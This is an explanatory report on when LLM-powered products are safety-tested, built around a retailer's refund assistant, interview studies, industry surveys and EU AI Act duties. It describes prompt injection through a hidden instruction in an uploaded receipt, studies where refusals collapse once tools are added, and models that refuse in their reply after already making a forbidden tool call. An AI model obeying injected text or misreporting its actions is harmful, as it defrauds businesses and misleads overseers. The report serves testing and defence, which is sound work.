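# When LLM-powered products are tested for safety, and what early tests miss

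## What are the stages of an LLM-powered product, and what can be tested at each?

An LLM-powered product is software in which a large language model (LLM) writes text or takes actions for users. Examples include customer-service chatbots and tools that write code, search legal files or turn a doctor's conversation with a patient into notes. Many of the companies that sell these products pay to use a base model from a supplier such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic and build the rest themselves.

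The rest of the product usually includes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the product sends to the model with every conversation. It may also include retrieval, which fetches documents for the model to read before it answers, and filters, which block certain messages to or from the model. If the model also calls tools (functions in other software, such as an order database) and takes several steps towards a goal, the product is an agent.

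Safety evaluation is any test or measurement of whether an LLM-powered product causes harm, is easy to misuse or acts outside its permissions. In one type of safety evaluation, called adversarial testing or red teaming, people or programs try to make the product fail. The name "red teaming" goes back to the Prussian army's war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces represented the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming from those games through Cold War simulations and computer security to AI.

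Ordinary tests use inputs that mirror the traffic developers expect, but for adversarial tests, Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* advises choosing inputs that could bring out bad behaviour. A product that fails 3% of its adversarial tests therefore shouldn't be expected to fail in 3% of real conversations.

### A retailer's support assistant

Suppose a retailer puts an assistant on its website. The assistant answers customers' questions from the retailer's policy documents, looks up orders and can issue refunds. It handles 50,000 conversations a day. The retailer rents the base model and supplies everything else.

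A malicious user can exploit this assistant, for instance by persuading it to refund a parcel that did arrive. An ordinary user can be harmed without an attacker, for example if a customer asks whether two cleaning products are safe to mix and the answer is wrong. The product can also take a harmful action, such as sending one customer's address to another. These three kinds of failure call for different tests, though a single incident can belong to more than one of them. In a prompt injection, someone places text in a message or document and the model wrongly follows it as an instruction. If an uploaded receipt contains such text and the assistant pays out, an attacker has caused the product to take a harmful action, possibly through an innocent customer who only forwarded the file.

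Quality failures are different from safety failures. An assistant that rambles or cannot find the returns page costs the retailer sales but endangers no one. The distinction is sometimes unclear, since a wrong return deadline may cost a customer the price of a sofa. Even so, a good quality score is not evidence that a product is safe.

### Why the supplier's tests do not cover the product

*Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of nineteen people who build LLM-powered products, distinguishes two levels of evaluation. Model-level evaluation measures what the LLM can do, mostly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Product-level evaluation covers the whole system, including the interface and the workflow around it, in the setting where people use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) draws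 a similar distinction from safety engineering. "Upstream" safety concerns whether a model would evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever the application. "Downstream" safety concerns a system in its context of use, the way engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads and speed limits.

The supplier of the retailer's model has not read the refund policy and does not know which tools the retailer will connect. Without that knowledge, it cannot detect some harms. *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI Snake Oil, gives the example of a phishing email, which is itself an ordinary email. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never reads. Similarly, a fraudulent refund request can match an honest one word for word, and the two can be told apart only by checking the delivery records.

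Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse imagery, which is harmful in any context. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket claims that safety is or is not a model property, and holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. On either view, the retailer has to test its refund policy, because the supplier cannot. Google's *Safety guidance* for its Gemini models puts the "onus" on developers to apply them responsibly, and OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers red-team their own application with both typical inputs and inputs meant to break it.

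A model that refuses harmful requests in the supplier's tests may stop refusing them inside a product, as often happened in several experiments from 2026. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave one small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, the same harmful requests in two settings. It refused 58% of them as a plain chatbot, but only 3% once an agent's role description, instructions for using tools and a list of tools were added. Most of the drop came from the structured, code-like format in which developers describe tools to a model. When the researchers rewrote those descriptions as plain text, the model's internal signals again separated harmful from harmless requests almost as well as before. They suspect that training leads the model to associate the structured format with taking action.

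*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found the same direction of change in five open models. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available. The tool versions of the requests also named specific tools, and this change in wording may explain part of the gap.

Stronger commercial models show the effect too, but its size varies widely. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-5.5 refused 80% of the time under an automated attack that keeps rewriting its request. Inside an agent, ChemToolAgent, the same model refused 6% of the time, and the attack's success rate rose from 2% to 60%. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which tested models that read images as well as text, reports a much smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6% of harmful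 requests without tools and 18.1% with them. Because these results differ so much, a retailer can't infer its own product's figure from them and has to measure it.

The product built around a model can also make it safer. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, ran six commercial and open models through adversarial scenarios and varied only the end of the system prompt. With a neutral prompt, GPT-5.2 made no forbidden tool calls in 31% of conversations. Adding three sentences urging caution raised that to 73%, while adding three sentences urging the model to use its tools lowered it to 16%. However, this measure counts a model that calls no tools as perfectly safe, even though such a model couldn't do tasks a retailer needs, such as issuing refunds.

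### Before release

At the **design** stage there is no software to test, but people can still look for flaws in the plan. Majumdar and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into seven stages, from inception to retirement. They want red teams to start at inception by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, how an adversary might exploit the system, and what it must never do. For the retailer, the most important choice is whether the assistant pays refunds itself or only proposes them to an employee. The typical mistake is to give the assistant too much permission, which a reviewer can spot in the plan months before anyone could demonstrate an attack.

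When the retailer **chooses a model**, it can compare the candidates using their suppliers' published test results and by sending each one the same harmful requests. Failures of the model itself first appear at this stage, such as abusive language, or refusing a request in English but complying with it in Polish. The comparison reveals little about how a model will handle the retailer's refunds. Microsoft (2026) warns developers that a model at the top of a public leaderboard may still do poorly with their own prompts, data, users and business rules.

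The **prototype** combines the chosen model with a first system prompt. Testers can now try to get the assistant to ignore its instructions, go off topic or promise a discount. They also have to decide what counts as a failure, and general-purpose safety filters are a poor guide to that. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), an account of product testing at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, describes a refund chatbot that receives a message about self-harm. A kind and sensible reply would pass an ordinary safety filter, but it would be a failure if the company wanted the chatbot to avoid the subject entirely. To apply such rules to thousands of answers, teams often use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an output passes. The judge also makes mistakes, so Goh and colleagues advise checking it against human verdicts.

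All this is offline evaluation, or testing on a prepared set of inputs, away from real users. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, and observes that writing them forces a team to agree on what the product should do. A retailer with no product yet has no failures of its own, so it must borrow or imagine them.

The next stage **connects documents and tools**, and it changes what testers can find more than any other step before release. For the receipt with a hidden instruction to produce a refund, the product has to pass the receipt's text to the model, the model has to follow the instruction and call the refund tool, and the payment system has to accept the call. Testers can't test this whole sequence until the parts are connected. During the prototype stage, they can usefully paste the text into a chat to see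 whether the model follows the instruction, but that tests only one step. The connected product may be safer than the chat test suggests, because a filter may remove the instruction or the payment system may reject refunds without an order number. It may also be less safe, because the tool descriptions may weaken refusals that held in the chat, as they did for Pan and colleagues.

At this stage, accidents can also happen without an attacker. Retrieval may fetch last year's returns policy, or a slow connection may lead the assistant to send the same refund twice. To catch these errors, testers have to check what happened in the other systems, because the assistant's reply may not show it. Even under the cautious system prompt, Cartagena and Teixeira counted 219 conversations in which a model declined a request in its reply after making a forbidden tool call. In an example from Anthropic's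 guide, the test for a support agent much like the retailer's checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100 and sent a confirmation, and that the refund is in the records.

More parts also make failures harder to explain. Van der Maden and colleagues found that teams could collect plenty of test results and still not know whether the prompt, the retrieval or the model caused a failure. This is a good reason to keep the narrower tests from earlier stages, which have fewer possible causes of failure.

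The **final check** takes place before launch and covers the whole product in the form that customers will use. Many companies set a release gate, a test result that the product must reach before a change can go live. In GovTech's pilot, an example of a large final check, Goh and colleagues tested two public-facing chatbots as black boxes, sending them messages and judging only the outputs. They used 1,600 basic hostile prompts and another 33,600 made by applying attack templates to the basic ones. The tests exposed risks that the developers could address before the public release.

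Goh and colleagues do not treat the score as a guarantee, because the prompts cover a limited range and a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time. An attacker can exploit that variation by trying repeatedly. If the assistant withstands a given trick 75% of the time, it has only a 42% chance of withstanding three attempts in a row. A poor score need not stop a launch either, since a measure such as a compulsory login may deter most abuse. Their plans for later work include "shift-left" testing, the software industry's term for moving tests earlier in development.

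### After release

In a **gradual rollout**, the retailer might send 1% of conversations to the assistant, about 500 a day, and raise the share if nothing goes wrong. It can now begin online evaluation, which measures the product's behaviour on real traffic. Pendleton, Gupta and Majumdar point out in *Red Teaming is a Critical Thinking Exercise* that people in production often behave differently from what developers assumed. They paste in whole email threads, change language halfway, or ask about a gift that somebody else bought. One source of surprises is what *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) calls the "threat-model coverage gap", the difference between the population that a test's designers had in mind and the population that the product serves. Because of this gap, an otherwise sound test can leave out whole groups of customers.

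An escaped failure is one that was present at release but that nobody noticed until afterwards. The term implies no blame. It covers both prompt injections that nobody tried and odd combinations of circumstances that no reasonable tester would have thought of.

During full **operation**, a product handles enough conversations for rare failures to appear. At 50,000 conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 will turn up about five times a day, though a test set of a few hundred would probably miss it. Attackers also learn. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) argues that companies also need to monitor the running system, because red teaming happens only at intervals and covers only the attackers its planners imagined. Microsoft recommends scoring a sample of live conversations, rerunning prepared test sets on a schedule to detect drift, and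 repeating the adversarial tests.

The product also goes through **later changes**. The retailer rewords the system prompt or moves to the supplier's next model. An employee in another department edits the returns policy, perhaps without knowing that the assistant reads it. Any of these changes can cause a regression, which means that something that worked before now works worse. Unlike an escaped failure of the original launch, a regression did not exist at launch, so no test at that time could have found it. The usual defence is continuous integration (CI), which runs automated checks each time developers change the product. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* extends those checks to the files that instruct an agent, and adds a new test after every incident. The returns policy gets the same protection only if the retailer treats an edit to it as a change to the product.

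Suppose that in its third month the assistant pays a refund it should not have paid. The cause may be a permission that somebody granted at the design stage, a hidden instruction that any tester could have tried once the refund tool was connected, a phrasing that only real customers use, or last week's edit to the returns policy. As with every failure after launch, the remedy depends on whether the company could have found the problem earlier and, if so, at which stage.

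## When do product teams carry out adversarial testing?

Most formal red teaming seems to happen after developers have built the product, but the evidence for this is thin. The study most relevant to timing is based on 17 interviews. Larger surveys cover whether and how people evaluate their products, but not when they red-team them.

### Red teaming as the last step before launch

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. They recruited on platforms such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked the first participants to suggest others. Eleven participants described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four said it happened just before public release. The paper doesn't specify whether those four are among the eleven. The time between a finished build and a launch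 can range from days to months.

Five of the participants were university researchers, and more than half of the group had been red teaming for less than a year. Some used "red teaming" for work closer to ordinary testing. One tested a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up, and part of her job was to see how it coped with a weak network connection. The count of eleven is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many product teams start late, though it does suggest that starting late is not unusual.

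Ren and colleagues name three organisational causes of weak red teaming: resistance, mediocrity and inertia. Resistance is the most closely tied to timing. By the end of development a company has spent its money and set its launch date, so a serious finding means expensive rework. One participant recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Another participant's team paused the sensors linked to a weather-forecasting system. The managers were furious and ordered the team to stop. The defenders could not repair the flaw, which lay in the system's architecture.

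Ren and colleagues use "mediocrity" to mean doing just enough to stay out of trouble with a regulator. One participant tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords, writing prompts to see whether the bot would produce any of them. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, because that was enough to avoid the regulators' attention.

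When red teamers know the defenders too well, they learn how their colleagues trained the model, keep attacking it along the same lines and overlook other methods. In one project, a manager assumed the engineers had already defended against attacks documented online and told the testers to skip them, even though adversarial tests are meant to check such assumptions.

Of these three causes, only resistance has much to do with when teams test, and it is partly a result of late testing as well as a cause. Problems found late are expensive to fix, so managers resent the findings and have little reason to invite the red team earlier next time. Mediocrity and inertia would weaken a test at any stage. For example, checking only a keyword list is as weak a test in week two as in week forty.

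Participants made similar complaints in interviews that van der Maden and colleagues conducted between February and May 2025. One described trying to join the conversation while colleagues were still coming up with a product, instead of "tacking safety on as a mitigation at the very end". Another said some teams launch without any evaluation.

### What teams do earlier

Some practitioners attack the product before formal red-teaming begins. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, 12 of whom begin with "vibe checks", trying out a prototype and judging its answers by feel. Some of these checks resemble adversarial testing, such as "hammering" the system to bring out its errors. One participant showed colleagues an imperfect prototype so that they would see it fail and think about what protections to build. Fifteen of the 19 also worked with experts in the product's field,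 often throughout development and sometimes in red-teaming sessions.

Some product teams do adversarial testing early, but much of it is informal, and developers often test their own work. A developer who tries twenty nasty messages and sees nothing alarming may not record them, in which case nobody can repeat the test when the supplier releases a new model. Eleven participants had tried to make their improvised checks reusable, but most of them had not got as far as they wanted.

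Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models, and want researchers to support the practice instead of replacing it. Their argument is persuasive for questions of taste, such as whether a fictional character sounds like a real person, but less so for safety, where rare failures matter. If a product fails in one of every 200 hostile conversations, a tester who tries twenty has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure.

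*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined the code repositories of AI agents and found that most of the automated tests were conventional regression tests. Tests of whether an agent stays within its boundaries and resists attacks in untrusted content were much less systematic.

One project in that study, oh-my-claudecode, does test some of its boundaries. For example, it checks that a fixed set of instructions comes first in what the model reads, and that the software rejects file paths designed to reach folders outside the permitted one. These checks examine the ordinary code around the model, so they are quick and should give the same result every time. The retailer from the previous section could similarly test whether its refund tool rejects another customer's order number. Testing whether the model obeys an instruction hidden in a receipt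 is harder, because the model may behave differently on the next run. A repository contains only the tests that developers saved there, so a study of repositories will miss a red team's manual work.

That variability makes it hard to test the model in continuous integration (CI). For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or in pilots. Three had tried to fit their agents into CI and were struggling. They had regression tests from older systems but had found no good way to adapt them to agents, whose answers vary and are hard for another program to mark right or wrong.

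If an agent passes each of 40 tests 95% of the time, and the results are independent, it will pass all 40 in only about 13% of runs. A release gate that required a perfect score would therefore block most changes, including harmless ones, and developers would have good reason to switch it off. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey at Microsoft in which 65.6% of respondents said that evaluations using LLMs were unreliable and that it often took several attempts to learn whether a failure was real.

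### Why red teamers distrust automated tools

Automated red-teaming tools generate attacks and assess the responses, which could in principle make adversarial tests cheap enough to run from the first prototype onwards. Ren and colleagues asked 15 red teamers about these tools, and 11 had high hopes for them but did not rely on the ones available.

They complained mainly about the tools' judgement. One participant, who oversees AI-written comments on a social media platform, said that tools could not assess some content accurately and that people still had to review it. Others said the tools were inaccurate, performed poorly or did not suit their needs. A researcher added that tools have trouble with a "cold start" in a new field, where human experts must first supply examples and principles for the tool to build on. This is a problem for early testing because such examples are scarcest for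 new products.

One red teamer in the same interviews needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a system but found little on the web. He successfully used ChatGPT to rewrite each item into many variants, and the whole team adopted the method. ChatGPT varied examples that a person had chosen, which is easier than deciding whether an answer is harmful.

These complaints are too general to show what the tools could do. Ren and colleagues recorded opinions and did not measure any tool's performance. Their paper appeared in November 2025, so the participants were describing an older generation of tools. The interviews do show that a company can have an automated tool and still leave the testing to people, who usually get involved later.

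### What the surveys count

Larger surveys give a rough idea of how many teams test at all, but most count every kind of evaluation, including checks of tone or accuracy that may be unrelated to safety.

In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* survey of 1,340 respondents in November and December 2025, 52.4% said their organisations ran offline evaluations and 37.3% said they ran online ones. Among organisations that already had agents in production, 22.8% did neither. Recording what agents do was far more common than testing them, at 89%.

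The offline testing figure is this survey's closest indication of when teams test, since they generally run offline tests before a release. But teams can also run them afterwards, for instance to compare a new model with the old one. The figure also combines ordinary and adversarial testing, so a team that only asks routine questions about the returns policy counts the same as one that tries to obtain fraudulent refunds.

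Applause, a company that sells software testing, asked specifically about adversarial testing in its survey for *State of Digital Quality in AI 2025* (2025). Of 619 respondents, 32.5% said they used adversarial testing or red teaming on AI products, compared with 51.5% who used usability testing. Applause's announcement of the survey gives a total of more than 4,400 participants, but that total includes consumers, who were not testing products.

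A year later, Applause's *AI Adoption Surges* reported human-led red teaming at 39% and automated red teaming at 23%. These figures do not establish a rise, because the earlier survey gave a single figure for red teaming. If the same teams could choose both answers, the share doing any red teaming could be between 39% and 62%. According to Applause's *The State of Digital Quality in Testing AI 2026* (2026), the respondents included members of Applause's own community of testers. Some respondents were also working on image recognition or predictive analytics, which need not involve a language model. Neither year's published figures show at what stage the red teaming took place.

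In Applause's *Testing AI in 2026* (2026), 46.5% of respondents said they relied on human sentiment and usability to decide whether an AI feature was ready for production. Human sentiment and usability are reasonable measures of quality, but not of safety.

LangChain and Applause both sell products or services for evaluating AI, so they benefit if readers conclude that the industry tests too little, which could make the gap look too large. Their respondents also chose to take part and probably take testing more seriously than most, which could make the gap look too small. Neither survey provides a way to correct for these biases.

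Academic researchers have no product to sell, but their survey samples are small or narrow. Nahar and colleagues emailed 12,878 people at Microsoft and received 332 responses, 182 of them about LLM features. In their results, 76.6% confirmed that manual testing was common but laborious, and 36.3% reported missing or inconsistent evaluation methods. Van der Maden and colleagues later cited the first figure as the share of effort teams spend on manual testing and the second as the share of teams with proper evaluation methods, but the original table does not support either reading.

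Nahar and colleagues also interviewed 26 people, ten of whom mentioned bugs that had reached production. One said that in unusual cases, a feature would output its "entire command", presumably its system prompt. The study is from 2024 and covers one company, so it is best read as an early data point.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues received 306 valid survey responses, 86 of them about agents in production or in pilots. Only 31 people answered the question about evaluation methods, of whom 23 relied on human checking and 16 used an LLM judge. "Human checking" covers both an expert who tries out a prototype and an employee who approves the agent's actions after launch, so the count of 23 doesn't show whether the checking happened before or after launch.

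Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 15 had no benchmark set, meaning a collection of tasks with known correct answers. These teams relied on methods such as user feedback, monitoring in production and A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different groups of users. All three methods need people who are already using the product. A team without a benchmark may still have red-teamed its agent before launch, but much of its evidence about the agent's ordinary behaviour must come after users arrive.

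### Why testing comes late

Building a test set takes a lot of work, and teams do it before the product has earned anything. One team that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed spent months writing its first 40 or so test scenarios, and another six months expanding them to about 100. In regulated fields such as insurance, teams found no public data to use and had to write examples with experts. One standard test set for all clients would have been impractical for a company that makes voice agents, because the company adapts each agent to the client's tools, products and local way of speaking.

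Ready-made adversarial prompts are cheaper, but they may not fit the product. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets. They concluded that these practitioners' ideas about risk lead them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular users. For example, a public dataset might contain hundreds of requests for bomb-making instructions but no fraudulent refund requests for parcels that were delivered.

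Teams also wait because they have **no complete system to test** until developers have connected the model to its documents and tools. Teams can take even longer to work out what to test for. One participant told van der Maden and colleagues that she did not know what "good" looked like until a product was out in the world. Insurance teams in the study by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues learn whether an agent was right only from real consequences, such as a financial loss or a delay in approving a patient's treatment.

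Some teams respond to this uncertainty by limiting what the agent can do. Six of the 20 teams gave their agents read-only access, and three ran them in isolated or simulated environments. Teams also reported releasing agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there do less damage and a person is on hand to correct them. These precautions are sound and help explain why the practitioners ranked security below output quality. Adversarial testing is still necessary, because a read-only agent may still reveal a confidential document to the wrong person. Of the agents in the survey for which practitioners described data handling, 69% retrieved confidential or sensitive data.

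In many companies, no one is clearly responsible for adversarial testing. Applause asked survey respondents who mainly performs red teaming or safety evaluations, offering as possible answers the quality-assurance team, the security team, outside testers and the original developers. It warns that developers who examine their own work can miss critical flaws. Its executives say that many companies lack red-teaming expertise, though Applause sells a remedy for this shortage. Nearly 10% of respondents had no dedicated budget for testing AI.

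Even where a red team exists, it may have little authority. Ren and colleagues describe a government project in which six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. In another case, the whole red team consisted of four part-time interns. Such a team would struggle to insist on attending the first design meeting or to delay a launch. In the study by van der Maden and colleagues, ten participants spent time persuading coworkers that evaluation deserved any resources.

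**Launch pressure** affects the beginning of a project as well as its end. One of those ten explained that an early project has to compete for money inside the company. At that point, evaluations with users matter only insofar as they help the project win funding. A red-team report full of successful attacks would not help. By the time the project has funding, it also has a launch date. According to one participant in the study by Ren and colleagues, companies trying to catch up with market leaders treat security as a matter of avoiding mistakes and keeping their users.

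Companies sometimes delay a release despite pressure to launch. Applause describes a credit card company that was developing a chatbot to recommend restaurants. The chatbot often ignored the cuisine that the customer asked for and misunderstood words such as "fancy" and "romantic". The company delayed the release after feedback from Applause's testers. Any manager could see these quality problems by trying the chatbot, whereas a prompt injection that works once in fifty attempts is easier to dismiss.

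### Results that teams cannot act on

Testing earlier would help only if teams could use what they found. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, and 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. The researchers call this problem the **results-actionability gap**.

Sometimes a test result does not make clear what the team should do. One team tested a chatbot with a young Black woman who found it patronising, which had not occurred to the developers. They accepted the criticism but could not tell whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona, the length of its answers or the order of the conversation. Numerical scores can be just as hard to act on. Another participant asked her colleagues what they would do if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness, a measure of whether answers rest on the retrieved documents. The best answer she got was that they would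 watch for trends, and nobody replied when she asked whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product.

In other cases, teams can see the result but not its cause. One participant described having to develop a new set of tests to find the source of a single problem, and some teams found it easier to start again.

The gap is most damaging when results arrive late. One participant said that when evaluators report a problem near the end of development without a solution, colleagues decide to launch and deal with it later. The team is then "stuck with known issues that nobody's ever going to invest in". If such a problem later harms a customer, it isn't an escaped failure, though it may look like one from outside. The team knew about the problem before release, so a better test would not have found anything new. Testing earlier would have given the team more time to fix it.

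Van der Maden and colleagues recommend planning evaluation alongside the product. One participant's team begins by listing the outcomes that must never happen, turns them into requirements and links every test to a requirement, so when a test fails, the team knows at once which requirement the product has broken. Another participant advised building the evaluation tools before the features. The researchers also suggest changing one thing at a time, so that a team can see what each change did. These ideas are sensible, but the evidence for them is what a few practitioners said about their own work, and the study does not compare teams that followed the advice with teams that did not.

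A successful adversarial attack helps the team by giving it a specific input to test again, but the remedy may still be unclear. Suppose the retailer's assistant follows hidden instructions in four out of 100 malicious receipts. The team could reword the system prompt, add a filter or switch to another model, but it might need weeks to learn which of these works. It could also require an employee to approve every refund, which would give the company a chance to stop wrongful payments before anyone knows why the model was fooled. At the design stage, the team would only have to add this step to its plan, but a week before launch, the retailer would need a new approval screen and enough staff to use it.

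## What do laws and standards require before and after release?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires companies to test AI products in its high-risk class before release and monitor them afterwards. The testing rules start in December 2027 at the earliest, and the retailer's assistant probably falls outside the high-risk class. Guidance from the United States, Singapore and the security organisation OWASP is more relevant to the assistant, but it is voluntary.

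### Tests before release under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the Act bans some uses, such as most systems that infer employees' emotions at work. High-risk systems must meet a long list of requirements, and chatbots must meet transparency requirements. The rest, which the Commission once estimated at 85% of all AI systems, have no specific requirements.

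Article 9, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it and to manage its risks throughout its life. The provider is roughly the company that releases the product under its own name. It must identify risks, estimate how serious they are in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", reduce them, and revisit the analysis using data gathered after release. Testing helps the provider choose its safeguards and check that the product performs consistently.

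Article 9 requires testing before release. It also calls for tests "as appropriate, at any time throughout the development process", which makes earlier testing a matter of judgement. The article gives no figures for metrics or "probabilistic thresholds", but the provider must choose both in advance, so it can't choose a passing score after seeing the results.

Article 9 does not mention red teaming either. But Article 3 defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. It is predictable that some customers will lie about parcels and, by now, that some uploaded files will contain hidden instructions. The tests must also cover the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including cybersecurity. A provider of a high-risk agent would struggle to cover all this without some adversarial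 testing, though it can choose the method.

"Before release" means before the first real use. A company that sends 1% of its conversations to a high-risk product has already put it into service, so the tests must come before the gradual rollout. A formal trial in real-world conditions doesn't count as a release if it meets the Act's safeguards. Article 2, as reproduced by ETO, a technology policy observatory, leaves ordinary testing and development before release outside the Act, so a team can attack an unfinished prototype without first meeting the rules for finished products.

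### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The provider must follow a written monitoring plan, which is part of the product's technical documentation. According to Recital 155, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the aim is for providers to use experience with the product to improve its design and make timely corrections. Article 72 doesn't specify how many conversations to check or how often. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan.

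Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people across several countries.

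The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not investigate by altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This matters for LLM-powered products because a developer may first respond to a failure by rewording the system prompt to see whether the problem goes away.

Article 73 requires reports only of failures that lead to serious harm. If an agent follows a hidden instruction to make a payment and an employee notices and cancels the payment in time, the failure doesn't have to be reported. Even if every required report were filed, many of the failures that tests before release had missed would be left out.

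### Which dates apply now

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates most relevant to LLM-powered products are now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers must mark AI-generated content, if their systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
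| Main high-risk rules, for listed uses such as employment and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Main high-risk rules, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Companies often replace the base model in an LLM-powered product, and the regulation does not specify whether this counts as a significant change.

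The postponement covers the testing duty in Article 9 but not the monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73. Article 73 takes effect on 2 August 2026, according to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the rules that define the high-risk class are also postponed, so it is unclear what monitoring and reporting the Act can require before December 2027. The law firm Paul, Weiss reported in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the Commission's guidelines on classification were still in draft when the amendments came out.

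### Who is responsible when a company builds on another's model

The retailer rents the base model but builds the assistant and offers it under its own name. Under Article 3, the retailer is therefore the provider of the assistant. It is also the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its authority. The company that supplies the base model is the provider of that model. If the retailer had bought a finished chatbot from a software company, the software company would normally be the provider and the retailer only the deployer.

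Under Article 25, a deployer later becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a system that wasn't high-risk a new purpose that makes it so. A company that turned a general office assistant into a tool for screening job applicants would take on the provider's duties, including testing.

In such cases, the 2026 amendments require the original provider to share technical documentation and known failure modes, and to give the new provider access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly ruling out high-risk uses of its system. A company that supplies the base model for a high-risk product must also agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. These provisions are among the postponed rules, but once they apply, they should make product-level tests easier to design, because the product's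 provider will know more about where the model tends to fail.

### Does a new model or prompt require a new test?

The Commission says that changes to an AI system have, in principle, no legal consequences unless the system is high-risk. A "substantial modification" to a high-risk system can require a new conformity assessment, the process of showing that the system meets the high-risk requirements.

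A change counts as substantial if it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system, or if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment. A provider that includes future model upgrades in its first assessment may therefore avoid a second one.

The definition is based on a change's effect and does not distinguish between models and prompts. This is sensible because Cartagena and Teixeira found that three sentences in a system prompt could greatly change how often a model made forbidden tool calls. But the provider has to work out whether an edit affects compliance, which may require a test. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels research centre CERRE, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps supervise the Act, was still drafting guidelines on the subject in June 2026.

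### Voluntary guidance

The US standards agency, NIST, publishes two relevant guides. The first is the generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), also known as AI 600-1. It covers risks from design to decommissioning, focusing on testing before deployment and disclosing incidents. It suggests actions but lets each organisation choose its own evidence and pass marks. For example, it suggests reassessing a model's risks after adding retrieval, or when using another company's model for a purpose the initial tests did not cover. Under that suggestion, the retailer would test again when it connects the policy documents. NIST acknowledges the "generally immature state of the science of AI measurement and safety", which helps explain why the profile offers so few numbers.

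NIST's second guide, SP 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), adapts the agency's secure software advice to AI. It is for companies that build on other people's models as well as those that train their own. It lists red teaming as one way to test AI models during development. The underlying framework asks teams to document the results and record each problem alongside their other development work. The guide recommends retesting a model after retraining or when developers add new data sources. A team that retested only in those cases could miss a regression caused by rewording the system prompt.

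OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common web security flaws, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* in 2025. The guide divides red teaming into four parts: the model, its implementation, the surrounding infrastructure, and the product's behaviour while running. Testers can examine the model before the product exists, but they need a working system to test how the product behaves. Red teaming produces a set of findings for the company to fix, and the guide treats it as continuing work.

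The closest match to the retailer's situation is the *Starter Kit for Safety Testing of LLM-Based Applications*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in draft in 2025. It covers testing finished applications for false answers, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Testers examine the application's outputs and can also test components, such as retrieval or filters, separately. Component tests may help with the problem van der Maden and colleagues found, where teams could see a bad result but not its cause.

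None of these four documents is binding on its own, but a business customer could require a supplier to follow one by contract. Otherwise, the company decides whether a new model or prompt needs more testing.

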